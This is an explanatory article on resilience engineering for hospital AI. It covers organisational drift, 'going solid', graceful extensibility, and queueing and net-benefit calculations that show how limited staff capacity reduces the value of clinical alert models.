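# Resilience engineering for clinical AI: visible staff capacity and explicit failure boundaries

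## Resilience engineering and the limits of safe hospital operation

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety science that studies how people and organisations keep complicated work going when demand exceeds what they planned for or something unexpected happens. Its researchers have worked on aviation, nuclear power, railways, space mission control and anaesthesia. The field began with a symposium of fourteen researchers in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson edited its first book two years later, and from about 2012 a group of clinicians and academics built up a medical offshoot, Resilient Health Care.

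Resilience engineering matters for hospital AI because every clinical AI system eventually creates work for someone. Early-warning models use vital signs and laboratory results to estimate which patients are about to deteriorate. Image-reading systems look for signs of disease in scans and X-rays. Conversational systems answer questions from patients or staff, and agents carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as booking a test or drafting an order. These systems leave people with alerts to answer, suspicious scans to review, frightened patients to help or half-finished tasks to complete.

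An invented case shows how a correct alert can go unanswered when staff are busy. At 02:40, on a 28-bed medical ward, an early-warning model raises an alert for a patient whose breathing has quickened and whose blood pressure has gradually dropped. She has a bloodstream infection and needs antibiotics soon. One of the two nurses on duty is with a patient who has fallen, the other is halfway through a blood transfusion check and cannot leave it, and the doctor on call is at a cardiac arrest two floors away. The alert stays on a screen at the nurses' station for fifty minutes.

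A technical evaluation would count that alert as a true positive, even though it would not help the patient. The fault lies in the fit between the model and the ward, which is what resilience engineers work on.

### Resilience, robustness and reliability

Safety depends on context in a way that reliability does not, though everyday speech treats the two as near-synonyms. A component is reliable if it does its specified job every time. The model on the invented ward was reliable, since it raised an alert when the patient's condition called for one, but that did not make the ward safe. Leveson (2026) points out in *Safety-III* that a hospital may use a treatment reliably for years until conditions change and the treatment becomes unsafe, even though it is as reliable as before.

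Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbances that designers foresaw and prepared for. A model is robust to missing blood results if its developers designed it to work without them, and a rota is robust to a nurse calling in sick if it names a substitute.

Resilience is the ability of a system to keep working when it meets demands or events outside its design. Suppose that on the same night a coach crash fills the emergency department, and the rota's substitute is already on shift. The ward shows resilience if the ward sister borrows a nurse from the surgical floor, moves the two sickest patients within sight of the desk and asks the pharmacist to help with the transfusion check, a combination of steps that no protocol prescribes.

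In *Defining the boundaries and operational concepts of resilience*, Wiig, Aase and colleagues (2020) find that the term's meaning varies across engineering, psychology and ecology: it can mean returning to a former state, growing personally after adversity, or reorganising so that core functions survive. The definition from Hollnagel and his co-editors that health researchers often use covers "both expected and unexpected conditions", so it includes much of what others would call robustness. For clinical AI, the narrower sense of coping with unexpected conditions is more useful. A hospital can test in advance whether an AI system and its users cope with foreseen problems, but their ability to cope with unforeseen ones depends on the capacity they have in reserve.

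### What a resilient ward does

Hollnagel describes resilience as something an organisation does. He holds that one can say beforehand at most that an organisation has the potential for resilience, and he names four such potentials.

- *Responding* is knowing what to do and being able to do it. On the ward, somebody can leave their present task, reach bed 14 and start treatment.
- *Monitoring* is knowing what to look for. The sister watches her patients' scores, and also how many alerts nobody has yet opened.
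- *Learning* is drawing on experience. The team goes back over the nights when alerts waited, and over the nights when they did not.
- *Anticipating* is knowing what to expect. The sister knows that Tuesday's long operating list will send her five fresh surgical patients by evening, and she asks for an extra pair of hands at noon.

Wiig and colleagues stress that the four potentials depend on one another, so that weak monitoring, for example, undermines the response. This matters for AI because an early-warning model adds only to the monitoring of patients, which is one part of one potential. The model does not by itself improve responding, and each alert takes up clinician time that is also needed to respond.

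Hollnagel also gave the field its best-known pair of labels, Safety-I and Safety-II. Under Safety-I, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, and managers improve it by finding and fixing the causes of failures. Under Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right, and managers study how everyday work succeeds. Safety-II treats people as the resource that makes a system flexible, whereas Safety-I treats them mostly as a hazard. After the night of the missed alert, Safety-I reviewers would ask who should have opened the alert and why they did not. Safety-II reviewers would also look at the previous month, when the same few nurses answered nearly every alert, and ask how they managed. They might find that the nurses relied on a healthcare assistant who habitually read the screen aloud as she passed, and who was on leave the week the alert was missed.

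No procedure would include the assistant's habit. Resilience engineers call the procedure *work as imagined* and the habit part of *work as done*. On paper, a nurse acknowledges each alert as it arrives and phones the doctor. In practice, she may look at the patient first, repeat the blood pressure because she knows the doctor will ask for it, and phone about two patients in one call.

Sujan (2016), in *What keeps patients safe?*, describes how an ambulance crew queuing outside a hospital may pass its patient to another waiting crew so that it can leave for the next call. The second crew knows the patient less well, which makes its handover to the emergency department poorer. The first crew accepts this to reduce the danger to people in the community who are waiting for an ambulance, and sometimes breaks formal rules to do so. Sujan argues that such trade-offs are often what keeps patients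 safe. An observer who checks only whether the crew followed the rules would see a violation and miss the safety benefit.

The same gap between instructions and practice exists wherever people work. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, remarks that workers never follow instructions to the letter in practice, and that civil servants can strike by starting to follow theirs exactly. People who write instructions for one task cannot see which other tasks will compete with it on the day. An AI developer makes the same mistake when designing for a nurse who has nothing else to do.

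### Rasmussen's model: how organisations drift towards accidents

Local adjustments keep work going, but they can also add up to changes the organisation never decided to make. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, built the standard account of how this happens. He read the court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl and on the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. He concluded that the organisations had moved step by step towards an accident under pressure to save money, rather than suffering a coincidence of independent errors. Each department had made sensible savings without being able to see what the others were doing.

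A hospital's operating point can be drawn as a dot on a map, marking the hospital's current state. Three boundary lines enclose the dot.

A hospital that crosses the first line fails economically because it spends more than it can sustain. Past the second line, the workload is more than staff can or will carry. Past the third line, called the accident boundary, performance is unacceptable and accidents happen. The margin is the distance from the operating point to the accident boundary.

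Managers push the dot away from economic failure by asking for efficiency, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways of working. Nobody intends harm, but these two steady pressures both move the dot towards the boundary where accidents happen. The dot also jitters constantly as people improvise around local conditions, which Rasmussen compared to the Brownian motion of molecules in a gas. Safety campaigns push the dot back, but only while someone keeps them up.

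The drift is hard to stop because people feel the first two lines every day, in budgets and fatigue, while the third stays hidden. Hospitals, like chemical plants, have several defences against the same hazard. If a nurse skips the second check on a drug dose, the first check has nearly always caught any error, so the nurse saves two minutes and sees no harm. Rasmussen concluded that where cost pressure dominates, these defences tend to decay over time, until an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour can trigger an accident.

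In *Going solid*, Rasmussen and the physician Richard Cook added a marginal boundary to Rasmussen's model, some way inside the accident boundary (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005). This is the limit of acceptable practice that an organisation sets for itself, often without writing it down. A ward might hold that one nurse must always be free of direct care at night. When staff notice that they have crossed the boundary, they quickly move back inside it and call the event a near miss.

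The marginal boundary is socially defined, and it shifts over time. A painful, publicised accident moves it sharply inwards, while a long quiet period lets it drift outwards, which Cook and Rasmussen call "flirting with the margin". For example, a ward may run without a free nurse one night because it has no alternative, then do so again the next week after nothing goes wrong. Two months later, staff see a free nurse as a luxury from the past, and the ward works every night in conditions it once treated as an emergency, without knowing how close it is to the real limit, which only an accident would reveal.

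The model has some support from simulation. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns it into equations, and the simulations reproduce both the drift and the flirting with the margin. They show that the mechanism is internally consistent and would produce the behaviour Rasmussen described, but they do not measure how far or how fast any actual hospital drifts.

Rasmussen also compared the ways of fighting the drift. The obvious one is to widen the margin with better equipment, and he expected people to use up the gain by adapting to it, as he thought they had with ships' radar and anti-lock brakes. Worse, a redesign can make the final loss of control more abrupt. His preferred approach was to identify the boundaries of safe operation, make them visible to the people doing the work, and let those people practise coping near them. He thought this might also be more efficient, since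 working close to a known edge can be safer than insisting on a large margin that pressure will wear away unseen. He offered this as the most promising direction and had no trial to report. (The failure boundary of an AI system, a stated condition beyond which it must not continue alone, is a line of another sort: somebody chooses it and writes it down, whereas nobody chooses where accidents begin.)

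### "Going solid": a hospital without slack

Cook and Rasmussen took their title, "Going solid", from nuclear engineers' slang for a steam boiler filling completely with water. A boiler is manageable as long as it holds both water and steam, because steam compresses and absorbs changes in pressure. When the boiler goes solid, its behaviour changes suddenly and dangerously.

Spare beds and staff time absorb disruptions in a hospital, much as steam cushions pressure changes in a boiler. If intensive care is full, a critically ill patient can wait in the recovery room or the emergency department with little effect on other units. Engineers call this arrangement loosely coupled. Once every unit is full, patients have nowhere to wait, and an event in one unit immediately affects all the others.

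Their main case comes from a large American hospital. Near the end of a routine operation on patient A, the nurse rang the recovery room to say that he was coming. The recovery room had no space and put the transfer on hold, which left the operating theatre blocked. One of the recovery places held patient B, who should have gone straight to intensive care but couldn't because patient C was in the bed. Patient C was well enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was still occupied by patient D, who was ready to leave and was waiting for a relative to drive him home.

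The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. Senior managers began deciding individual bed moves and surgical start times themselves, and the hospital created a nursing post to centralise bed allocation. In another incident, a team had anaesthetised a patient while still waiting for an intensive care bed to come free, as had become routine. The patient who was due to leave that bed then got worse, and the team had to call off the operation.

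The effect on the model can be expressed in symbols, though Cook and Rasmussen do not use them. Let *m* be the margin and *d* the largest movement of the operating point that a bad shift is likely to bring. The danger grows as *d* approaches *m*. As the marginal boundary creeps outward, *m* can shrink over months without anyone remarking on it. Going solid increases *d* abruptly, because small events now have large consequences. Hospitals tend to go solid when they are already running near their limits, so *d* jumps when *m* is smallest.

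When a hospital is full, staff also learn to hide spare capacity. Cook and Rasmussen describe staff who overstate how sick their patients are so that the workload formula will assign more nurses, or who report a free bed as still "being cleaned". Some keep a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the bed for a surgical case later in the day. Each tactic protects one unit, but together they prolong the shortage that prompted them. They also cause the hospital's own figures to understate its spare capacity. Any plan to show AI systems or their users how much spare capacity staff have must account for this, because the people who supply the figures have good reasons to understate it.

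Two decades ago, when many hoped information technology would greatly improve patient safety, Cook and Rasmussen were wary of it. They accepted that it might push the accident boundary outwards, but expected organisations to use up the gain by letting the marginal boundary creep outwards too. They also warned that information technology is itself a powerful form of coupling. In some installations, bar-code systems for giving drugs had already taken away nurses' freedom to adjust to local conditions.

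That warning applies closely to a hospital-wide early-warning model. Before the model is introduced, staff on each ward notice their own sick patients independently. Afterwards, one piece of software scores every patient and may send its alerts to one response team, so a burst of alerts on the fourth floor can delay help on the second. If managers then cut back routine observation rounds because they are relying on the model, the hospital has turned a safety gain into an efficiency gain and made its wards more dependent on one another. Neither step is inevitable, and Cook and Rasmussen's evidence consists of a conceptual model and a handful of cases from practitioners. They also noted how little research existed on where hospitals actually operate. A hospital can go solid for weeks without causing a death, and its finances may even improve during that time.

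### Saturation, brittleness and graceful extensibility

David Woods, a safety researcher at Ohio State University, generalised this picture into the theory of graceful extensibility, which describes how any adaptive system behaves near its limits. Woods assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. It follows that every team, ward or machine can cope only within a certain range, and that events will sooner or later push it to the edge of that range.

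At the edge of safe operation, a unit is saturated, meaning it has no spare capacity to respond to one more demand. The two nurses had reached this state at 02:40. Queueing theory can be used to calculate how quickly waiting times grow as a unit approaches saturation. A brittle system performs well up to its limit and then collapses. Graceful extensibility, the opposite of brittleness, is the ability to respond to a surprise at that limit by finding capacity outside the normal arrangement.

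No single unit can hold enough reserve for everything, so extra capacity usually comes from neighbouring units. A surgical floor may lend a nurse to a ward in trouble, or it may refuse in order to protect its own staffing, which reduces the ward's room for manoeuvre. When units in a solid hospital hide beds, they are doing what Woods calls working at cross-purposes, where each unit does well by its own standards but the whole does badly.

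A second pattern of failure is *decompensation*, a term from medicine. A patient who is losing blood may hold a normal blood pressure for some time, because the heart beats faster and the vessels tighten. When the body has used up this reserve, the pressure falls steeply. Staff compensate in a similar way when load rises, by skipping breaks, shortening checks and putting off paperwork so that they can answer every alert. The response figures stay good until there is nothing left to skip. A manager who watches only whether staff answer alerts will learn of the problem when the response collapses, and would do better to watch what staff are giving up to keep answering them. Fire commanders try never to commit every crew at once, because extra crews arrive too late if they are called only when the need is certain.

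In a conference lecture, Woods said that systems as designed are more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, but fail less often than that brittleness would suggest because people in various roles fill the gaps. He considers this finding well established across domains. Designers therefore tend to mistake a good record for proof of good design. With clinical AI this mistake would be serious, because a hospital that sees few missed alerts may credit the software and cut the staff who were improvising to make up for its failures.

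### Clinical AI as part of the care system

Carl Macrae, a researcher at Nottingham University Business School, has done the most direct work on applying these ideas to AI. For *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024), he interviewed 35 people who build, use, manage or regulate AI in English healthcare, five of them twice. Seventeen were regulators or standard-setters, seven came from technology companies, and six were clinicians; the rest were healthcare managers and subject experts. He sorted their accounts using a framework he had derived from a single accident, in which an Uber self-driving car killed a person in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. He then matched each source of risk with a source of resilience. Five of these pairs are most relevant to staff capacity and stopping points.

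| Source of risk | What happens | Matching source of resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Failure cascade | A hospital has rebuilt a care pathway around one AI product, the product stops, and the trouble spreads faster than anyone can step in | The AI has a narrow, specified function that staff audit routinely |
| Vigilance dependency | Staff must keep up constant attention, for instance by checking every area that the AI marks on a chest X-ray | The AI works in the background and checks the human reading for errors |
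| Invisible automation | Staff cannot readily tell what state the system is in or what it has decided | The system shows its status and its reasoning |
| Supervisory degradation | The organisation gives too little support to the people who oversee the AI | Staff have training, and the authority to override |
| Hazard masking | A technical feature hides a danger, as when a neural network is highly confident and wrong | Outputs make plain what the system is unable to detect |

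The interviewees saw that the same software can help or harm depending on how a hospital uses it. Software that reads scans may replace a radiologist and shorten a backlog, or it may give every scan a second look. One developer feared that hospitals would use AI to cut corners and costs by employing fewer people. One clinician did not want a system that filled an urgent worklist with junk. Another advised using AI only for conditions that doctors get several chances to catch, because a miss does the most damage when there is little time to treat the disease. In each case, the risk comes from how the software, staffing and course of the illness combine, so testing the software alone would not reveal it.

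Macrae's interviews record what informed people worried about, and sometimes what they had seen, but not how often those things happened. He conducted them between August 2019 and August 2021, when the usual example of clinical AI was an image reader. Conversational systems built on large language models, and agents that act inside a patient's record, have become common since then. The concerns about invisible automation and cascades seem at least as pressing for an agent that takes ten steps before anyone checks them, though this is an extrapolation.

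Mark Sujan comes to the subject through research on clinical handover, the transfer of responsibility for a patient from one professional to another. Macrae cites later work by Sujan and his colleagues on the difficulty of adapting to technologies that displace or transform what people used to do. The 2016 paper does not concern AI, but its argument about handover is relevant to it. Hospitals had treated poor handovers as failures to transmit information and had introduced structured message formats, but Sujan found no reliable evidence in reviews of the literature that the formats had worked. A message can be complete and correct while the person receiving it has no time to take the patient on. This was the case with the alert for bed 14, and better wording would not have given the recipient more time.

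### Criticism of the field, and the reply

Resilience engineering has critics, and one of the sharpest helped to found it. The mildest complaint is about vocabulary. In *The Emperor has no clothes*, a critique of Safety-II, Cooper (2020) observes that the field goes by several names, including Safety-II, Safety Differently, and Human and Organizational Performance. Wiig and colleagues, who support the field, acknowledge that researchers dispute most definitions of resilience.

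Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT and a co-editor of that first book, goes further in *Safety III* (2020), arguing that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least seventy years. In a 2026 paper, she applies this argument to healthcare. Hospitals do not wait for an outbreak before introducing infection control, she argues, so the purely reactive approach that Safety-II claims to improve on was never the prevailing one. She also objects that "going right" is too vague to guide anyone, since it could describe patients enjoying their meals or a hospital saving on staff. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while polluting the river, so an increase in what goes right does not necessarily reduce what goes wrong.

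Leveson's third objection is the strongest one for clinical AI. Accidents are rare, and a long run of success increases confidence without lowering the risk, so an organisation that studies mainly its successes may wrongly conclude that it is safe. She wants engineers to start from hazards, the states of a system that can lead to loss, and design the system to prevent those states or keep them from causing harm. On the invented ward, the hazard would be "a deteriorating patient whom nobody is free to attend". This definition is much more useful than an instruction to make more things go right, and with it the hospital would have known what to count.

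Leveson's objection that Safety-I is a caricature is harder to apply to hospitals. In *Resilient Health Care*, Iflaifel, Lim and colleagues (2020) say that policymakers and managers typically concentrate on standardising practice and counting events that go wrong. Prevention may always have been the aim, as Leveson maintains, but much of everyday patient safety work still looks like what Hollnagel described.

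Defenders answer that they never proposed to scrap the older methods. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Hollnagel as saying that Safety-II differs from Safety-I in many ways but complements it. In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods and colleagues recast the two as ways of managing safety, one through centralised control and the other through guided adaptability. Wiig and colleagues, who also support the approach, warn that local adaptations can harm the wider system, and that talk of resilience can become an excuse for leaving nurses, doctors and even patients to make up for poor design and thin staffing.

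Leveson and resilience engineers still disagree about whether a system should depend on human adaptation. According to *safe by design* (2020), a practitioner's blog post, Leveson holds that the engineers of such a system have not finished their job, while resilience engineers think the dependence is unavoidable because every design is incomplete. The writer ends up agreeing with both, which is reasonable in a hospital. Designers have no excuse for relying on an alert clinician to catch a hazard they can foresee, such as a model reading a type of scan it was not trained on. But nobody can foresee everything, so the clinician still needs some slack. Leveson's own scheme also asks for systems in which people can be flexible and handle unexpected events, so the remaining disagreement is about how much a designer may leave to them.

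The complementarity reply does not, however, answer the criticism that the field has measured little. Iflaifel and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2019 and found 36 studies of resilient healthcare, most of them qualitative and based on interviews and observation. The studies were too different to pool statistically. The reviewers found tools for studying resilience that nobody had yet fully put into practice, and no agreed best method. They also said that interventions still needed to be developed, tested and evaluated. Descriptions of how wards cope are plentiful and often convincing, but the review suggests that the field still lacked evidence that hospitals harm fewer patients when they deliberately build up these capacities.

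## Response capacity: how many alerts and handovers staff can absorb

Response capacity is the number of alerts or handovers that available, qualified staff can act on in time. Testing whether spare capacity protects patients requires measuring it first.

A nurse who is present but occupied adds nothing to response capacity. At 02:40 on the invented ward, the rota listed two nurses and a doctor, but response capacity was zero. Capacity also depends on staff qualifications, since a healthcare assistant can repeat a blood pressure reading but cannot prescribe an antibiotic. The time allowed for a response depends on the illness. A team that could hold six conversations about long-term care before Friday may be unable to reach one patient in cardiac arrest within three minutes.

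Hospitals already keep several figures that can be mistaken for response capacity, including headcount and bed occupancy. Headcount is a poor measure for the reason just given. Bed occupancy is too, because a full ward of stable patients waiting for transport home may have more staff time to spare than a half-empty ward with two patients in shock. *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (2026) describes a simulation that separates bed capacity from staff capacity. It sends 64 patients into a unit with either 16 or 64 beds. The unit has either one nurse, one senior doctor and one junior doctor, or twelve nurses, four senior doctors and eight junior doctors. Some runs add staff in only one role. The researchers record the wait for a bed separately from the delay before staff start a task, because a patient can have a bed and still be waiting for care.

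Computing capacity is the least accurate measure of how many alerts staff can absorb. A faster server can score every patient each minute instead of each hour. This may produce alerts sooner, and possibly more of them, but it doesn't free any staff to respond.

### A queueing example

The numbers in this example are invented. Three nurses answer escalations from a hospital's early-warning model and have no other duties. An escalation takes 20 minutes on average, so each nurse can handle three an hour and the team can handle nine.

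| Escalations per hour | Share of nurses' time in use | Mean wait for a nurse | Share waiting over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 67% | 9 minutes | 10% |
| 7 | 78% | 18 minutes | 22% |
| 8 | 89% | 48 minutes | 48% |
| 8.5 | 94% | 108 minutes | 70% |

When escalations increase from six to eight an hour, demand rises by a third but the mean wait rises more than fivefold, even though the team's nominal capacity still exceeds demand. Waits grow this much because escalations arrive at random. Sometimes none comes for half an hour and then four come together, and the nurses cannot save the earlier free time to handle them.

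Now suppose that six alerts arrive each hour and one nurse is called away, leaving two who can handle six an hour between them. The queue will grow without limit, because the nurses lose time in quiet spells and have no spare capacity to make it up.

These figures come from the Erlang C formula, named after a Danish mathematician who worked out how many lines a telephone exchange needs. It gives the probability that a new arrival finds everyone busy:

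P(wait) = B / (A + B)

A = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

Here *c* is the number of nurses, λ (lambda) is the number of escalations arriving per hour, and μ (mu) is how many a single nurse can handle per hour. The load *a* is λ/μ, which is also the average number of nurses busy with escalations at any moment. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The formula holds only while *a* is smaller than *c*.

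With six arrivals an hour, *a* is 2, A is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and B is (8/6) × 3 = 4. The chance of having to wait is therefore 4/9, or 44%. Two further formulas turn that probability into waiting times:

mean wait = P(wait) / (cμ − λ)

P(wait longer than t) = P(wait) × e^(−(cμ − λ)t)

The term cμ − λ is the team's spare capacity, here 9 − 6 = 3 an hour. The mean wait is 0.444/3 of an hour, or about 9 minutes. For *t* = 0.5 hours, the last formula gives a probability of 0.444 × 0.223, or about 10%, of waiting more than half an hour.

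The same arithmetic gives the number of escalations a team can accept if the hospital lets no more than one in ten wait over half an hour. The limit is about 6 an hour for three nurses, 3.3 for two, and 0.9 for one. Losing one of three nurses therefore cuts response capacity by nearly half, and losing two cuts it by 85%. If the threshold is 15 minutes instead, three nurses can accept just under 5 escalations an hour.

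To meet the half-hour standard, the three nurses must be free for a third of their time. This free time looks like waste on a spreadsheet, and a manager under the cost pressure Rasmussen described would be tempted to fill it with other work.

### Where the formula fails on a ward

Erlang's formula assumes that arrivals are independent and come at a steady average rate. But ward alerts cluster, because nurses take observations on the same rounds and the laboratory returns blood results in batches. The average rate is also uncertain from day to day. According to a research summary from Columbia Business School, bringing surge staff into emergency departments helps substantially when uncertainty about the average rate is larger than the ordinary randomness of the system.

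It also assumes that nurses are interchangeable and take escalations in order of arrival, whereas real teams put the sickest patients first. *Emergency Department Patient Flow Optimization with an alternative care Threshold Policy* (2026) models this priority with two classes of patient and lets an urgent arrival interrupt the care of a less urgent one. The mean wait across all patients then overstates the wait for urgent patients and understates it for everyone else.

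Handling time also varies. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) models doctors who can either confirm an AI system's answer quickly or make their own diagnosis, and this choice affects how many patients they see. A hospital can therefore raise its apparent response capacity by encouraging quick confirmation, but its doctors then do less of the checking it relies on them for.

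On a ward, waiting can also add to the work. A patient with sepsis who waits an hour may need three staff instead of one, so a long queue slows the staff trying to clear it. The formula omits this effect and the interruptions from nurses' other care duties, so it underestimates waits.

Other omissions make the estimated waits too long. The estimates don't account for staff borrowing help or settling an escalation by telephone. At eight arrivals an hour, the queue would also take more than a 12-hour shift to reach its long-run average, so a team that starts the night with nothing waiting will see shorter waits than 48 minutes. For the person in charge of a shift, the next few hours matter more than the long-run average. *Interpretable Prediction Rules for Congestion Risk in Intensive Care Units* takes this short-term view and looks for unit states likely to lead to congestion soon.

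A real queue does not grow forever either, because staff would start to dismiss alerts unread long before that. A short queue on the screen can therefore mean either that the team is coping or that it has stopped reading the alerts. The formula is much better suited to showing how steeply waits rise near full load than to predicting the wait on a given night.

### Net benefit when staff cannot see everyone

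Queueing arithmetic gives the delay but not what the delay costs patients. For that, researchers who evaluate prediction models often use net benefit, which credits a model for the patients it flags rightly and charges it for those it flags wrongly:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and *n* the number of patients. The threshold *p* is the lowest risk at which clinicians think it worth intervening, and it determines how much a false positive counts relative to a true positive. A team with a 10% threshold would accept nine needless visits to reach one patient who needs a visit, so each needless visit counts for 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, of a true positive. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* gives the example of prescribing statins at a 7.5% risk of cardiovascular disease, which implies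 that the benefit to someone who would have had the disease is about 12 times the harm to someone who would not.

In another invented example, a model scores 1,000 patients at a 10% threshold and flags 100, of whom 30 need help. If staff see all 100, the net benefit is 0.030 − 0.070/9, or about 0.022. This is equivalent to finding 22 patients in every 1,000 with no false alarms.

But the team can see only 40. If it picks them at random, it will on average reach 12 of the 30 who need help and make 28 needless visits. Net benefit falls to 0.012 − 0.028/9, or 0.009, although the model's accuracy in a technical evaluation would be the same as before. Taking patients in order of arrival does no better than picking at random, unless the sickest come first.

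Ranking the 100 by predicted risk helps, by an amount that depends on how well the model sorts patients it has already flagged.

| Whom the team sees | Patients who need help | Needless visits | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 flagged patients | 30 | 70 | 0.022 |
| 40 at random | 12 | 28 | 0.009 |
| Top 40, fair ranking | 20 | 20 | 0.018 |
| Top 40, good ranking | 24 | 16 | 0.022 |
| Top 40, perfect ranking | 30 | 10 | 0.029 |

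With the good ranking, seeing 40 patients instead of 100 does not reduce net benefit. Six of the 60 patients left out need help, which is exactly 10%, so at a 10% threshold the benefit of visiting those six equals the burden of the 54 needless visits. The six still need help, and a hospital that finds it unacceptable to leave them out has in effect chosen a lower threshold. The perfect ranking, which no real model achieves, has a higher net benefit than seeing everyone because it avoids 60 needless visits.

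The calculation treats a flagged patient whom nobody reaches the same as one the model never flagged. She may fare worse if nearby staff assume that someone is already on the way.

### Advance care planning at Stanford

*A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) applied this kind of reasoning to a workflow that Stanford Hospital was planning. A model estimated which newly admitted patients were likely to die within a year, so that doctors could offer them advance care planning, a conversation that records what care a seriously ill person wants. The team trained and tuned the model on 97,683 past admissions. An experienced palliative care nurse read the charts of new patients, without seeing the model's output, and judged whether she would be surprised if each died within 12 months. She would not have been surprised for 29.2% of the 178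 patients in the analysis, and the researchers treated those patients as the ones who should have the conversation.

The study measured benefit in money, using healthcare costs from an earlier randomised trial of palliative care. Reaching the right patient saved $8,472, and approaching the wrong one cost $3,324. These figures imply a risk threshold of about 28%, where the expected saving equals the expected cost.

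The researchers then simulated 5,000 days of admissions, averaging 9.4 a day, and limited how many suitable patients doctors could talk to each day. With a limit of one conversation a day, the hospital got just under half the benefit it would have had with no limit. Each additional daily conversation added less benefit than the one before. At five a day, the hospital got almost all of the benefit, because four or more patients rarely needed the conversation on the same day.

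The time needed to arrange the conversation mattered as much as the number of slots. Over half of hospital stays lasted three days or less, and arranging the conversation could take days, partly because families had to attend. About 75% of the benefit remained if the average delay was two days, and 62.5% if it was four. When the researchers combined a cap of three conversations a day, an average delay of two days and a 10% refusal rate, about two thirds of the benefit remained.

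The study also compared adding an inpatient slot with following patients up in a clinic after discharge. A clinic that reached only half of the missed patients did more good than an extra slot, whatever the starting capacity, and in the combined scenario it raised the benefit to 76%. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022) quotes Nigam Shah, the study's senior researcher, as saying that without the analysis the hospital might simply have expanded the inpatient service. Shah said the workflow behind each saving might involve, for example, 21 steps, three people and seven handoffs over 48 hours.

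The cap in this simulation is less restrictive than a real one because it counts only suitable patients, so wrongly flagged patients never use up a slot. In the invented example above, needless visits took 28 of the 40 places. When Jung and colleagues counted everyone staff would have to follow up, including those wrongly flagged, a capacity of three a day fell well short of the best achievable result. The cap is strict in another respect, because a patient whom nobody reaches on the first day counts as lost even if she is still in the hospital on the second. The dollar values are also old and indirect, and one nurse made all the judgements of who was suitable. The percentages are less informative than the finding that lack of time and lack of slots need different remedies.

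### Fixed limits and limits that can stretch

Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, turned the adjustment into a general method. They define *realized net benefit* as the net benefit a hospital can obtain with the resources it has, and they provide formulas for calculating it before the model's output guides any care. They use four case studies of a hypothetical model for intensive care admission to distinguish an absolute constraint, such as having only three beds, from a relative one, where the hospital can add capacity but doing so has a downside. For example, staff can convert surgical beds for very high-risk patients, which recovers some of the lost benefit but raises the penalty for a false positive.

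In the earlier example, the team's 40 visits had a net benefit of 0.018 with the fair ranking. Suppose the surgical floor lends a nurse who can see ten more patients, and the hospital sets a 25% threshold for her visits to account for the harm her absence does to surgical patients. Each of her needless visits then offsets a third of a successful one, instead of a ninth. If four of her ten patients need help, she adds 0.004 − 0.006/3, or 0.002, and the total rises to 0.020. If only two do, the total falls slightly. The neighbouring units Woods describes make this calculation informally when they lend staff or refuse to. A hospital can use realized net benefit to make it in advance, provided it knows how many patients the team can see.

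### Matching the alert threshold to capacity

The hospital can also change how many patients the model flags, instead of accepting whatever number it produces. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, worked out how to do this for a system where an alert makes a response more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and where some patients get attention without an alert.

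In their introductory example, each of 100 people has a 10% chance of asking for a service, and a flag raises that chance to 60%. Flagging the top 40 produces 30 requests, 24 from the people flagged and six from the rest. If the service has 40 places, ten go unused, so it should flag 60 people. If it has only ten places and fills them at random, people with little to gain take places from those with more to gain, so it should flag 30. Choosing the threshold for accuracy alone gives the wrong number of flags in both cases.

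A simulation tested a sepsis alert using records from eight hospitals in the NewYork-Presbyterian system. A physician assistant covered 200 patients and could check only some of them in an eight-hour shift. Success meant that a patient who was about to develop sepsis got a check within the shift. With the sepsis model sold by the electronic records supplier Epic, the best rule was to flag the 16 patients (8%) with the highest risk scores whenever the assistant could make 28 checks or fewer. When the assistant could make more checks, the best rule flagged more patients, up to 40 patients for 40 checks. Fixed rules that flagged the top 20% or the top 40% lost up to 40% of the achievable successes. To make up a loss that large, the hospital would need about 67% more staff time.

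Capacity also affected which model was better. Epic's model had a higher AUC (0.826) than one the researchers trained themselves (0.806), meaning it was more likely to score a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. But when the assistant could make only 10 to 30 checks, the researchers' model found 13% more cases on average, because it was more accurate among the few highest-risk patients the assistant had time to see.

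The main results assume that the assistant picks at random among patients awaiting a check. When Chan and colleagues let the assistant favour high scores, the best threshold barely changed except at very low capacity, and the fixed rules still lost up to 50%. Sorting by score helped less than the invented example suggests, perhaps because a flag in their model only raises the chance of a check.

### Measuring capacity before deployment

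All of these calculations need a figure for staff capacity, which is usually their weakest part. Chan and colleagues took the 200 patients per assistant, and the 10% and 60% chances of a check, from a clinician they worked with, then tried every capacity from 10 to 100 checks. Jung and colleagues also tried a range of daily limits. *Beyond predictive metrics* describes a simulation of readmissions to the emergency department at a Los Angeles hospital. In it, a provider takes the top two patients each day, and the researchers subtract the provider's wages from the savings. Testing a range is an honest way to handle a missing measurement, but a hospital about to switch on a model needs to know where it falls in that range.

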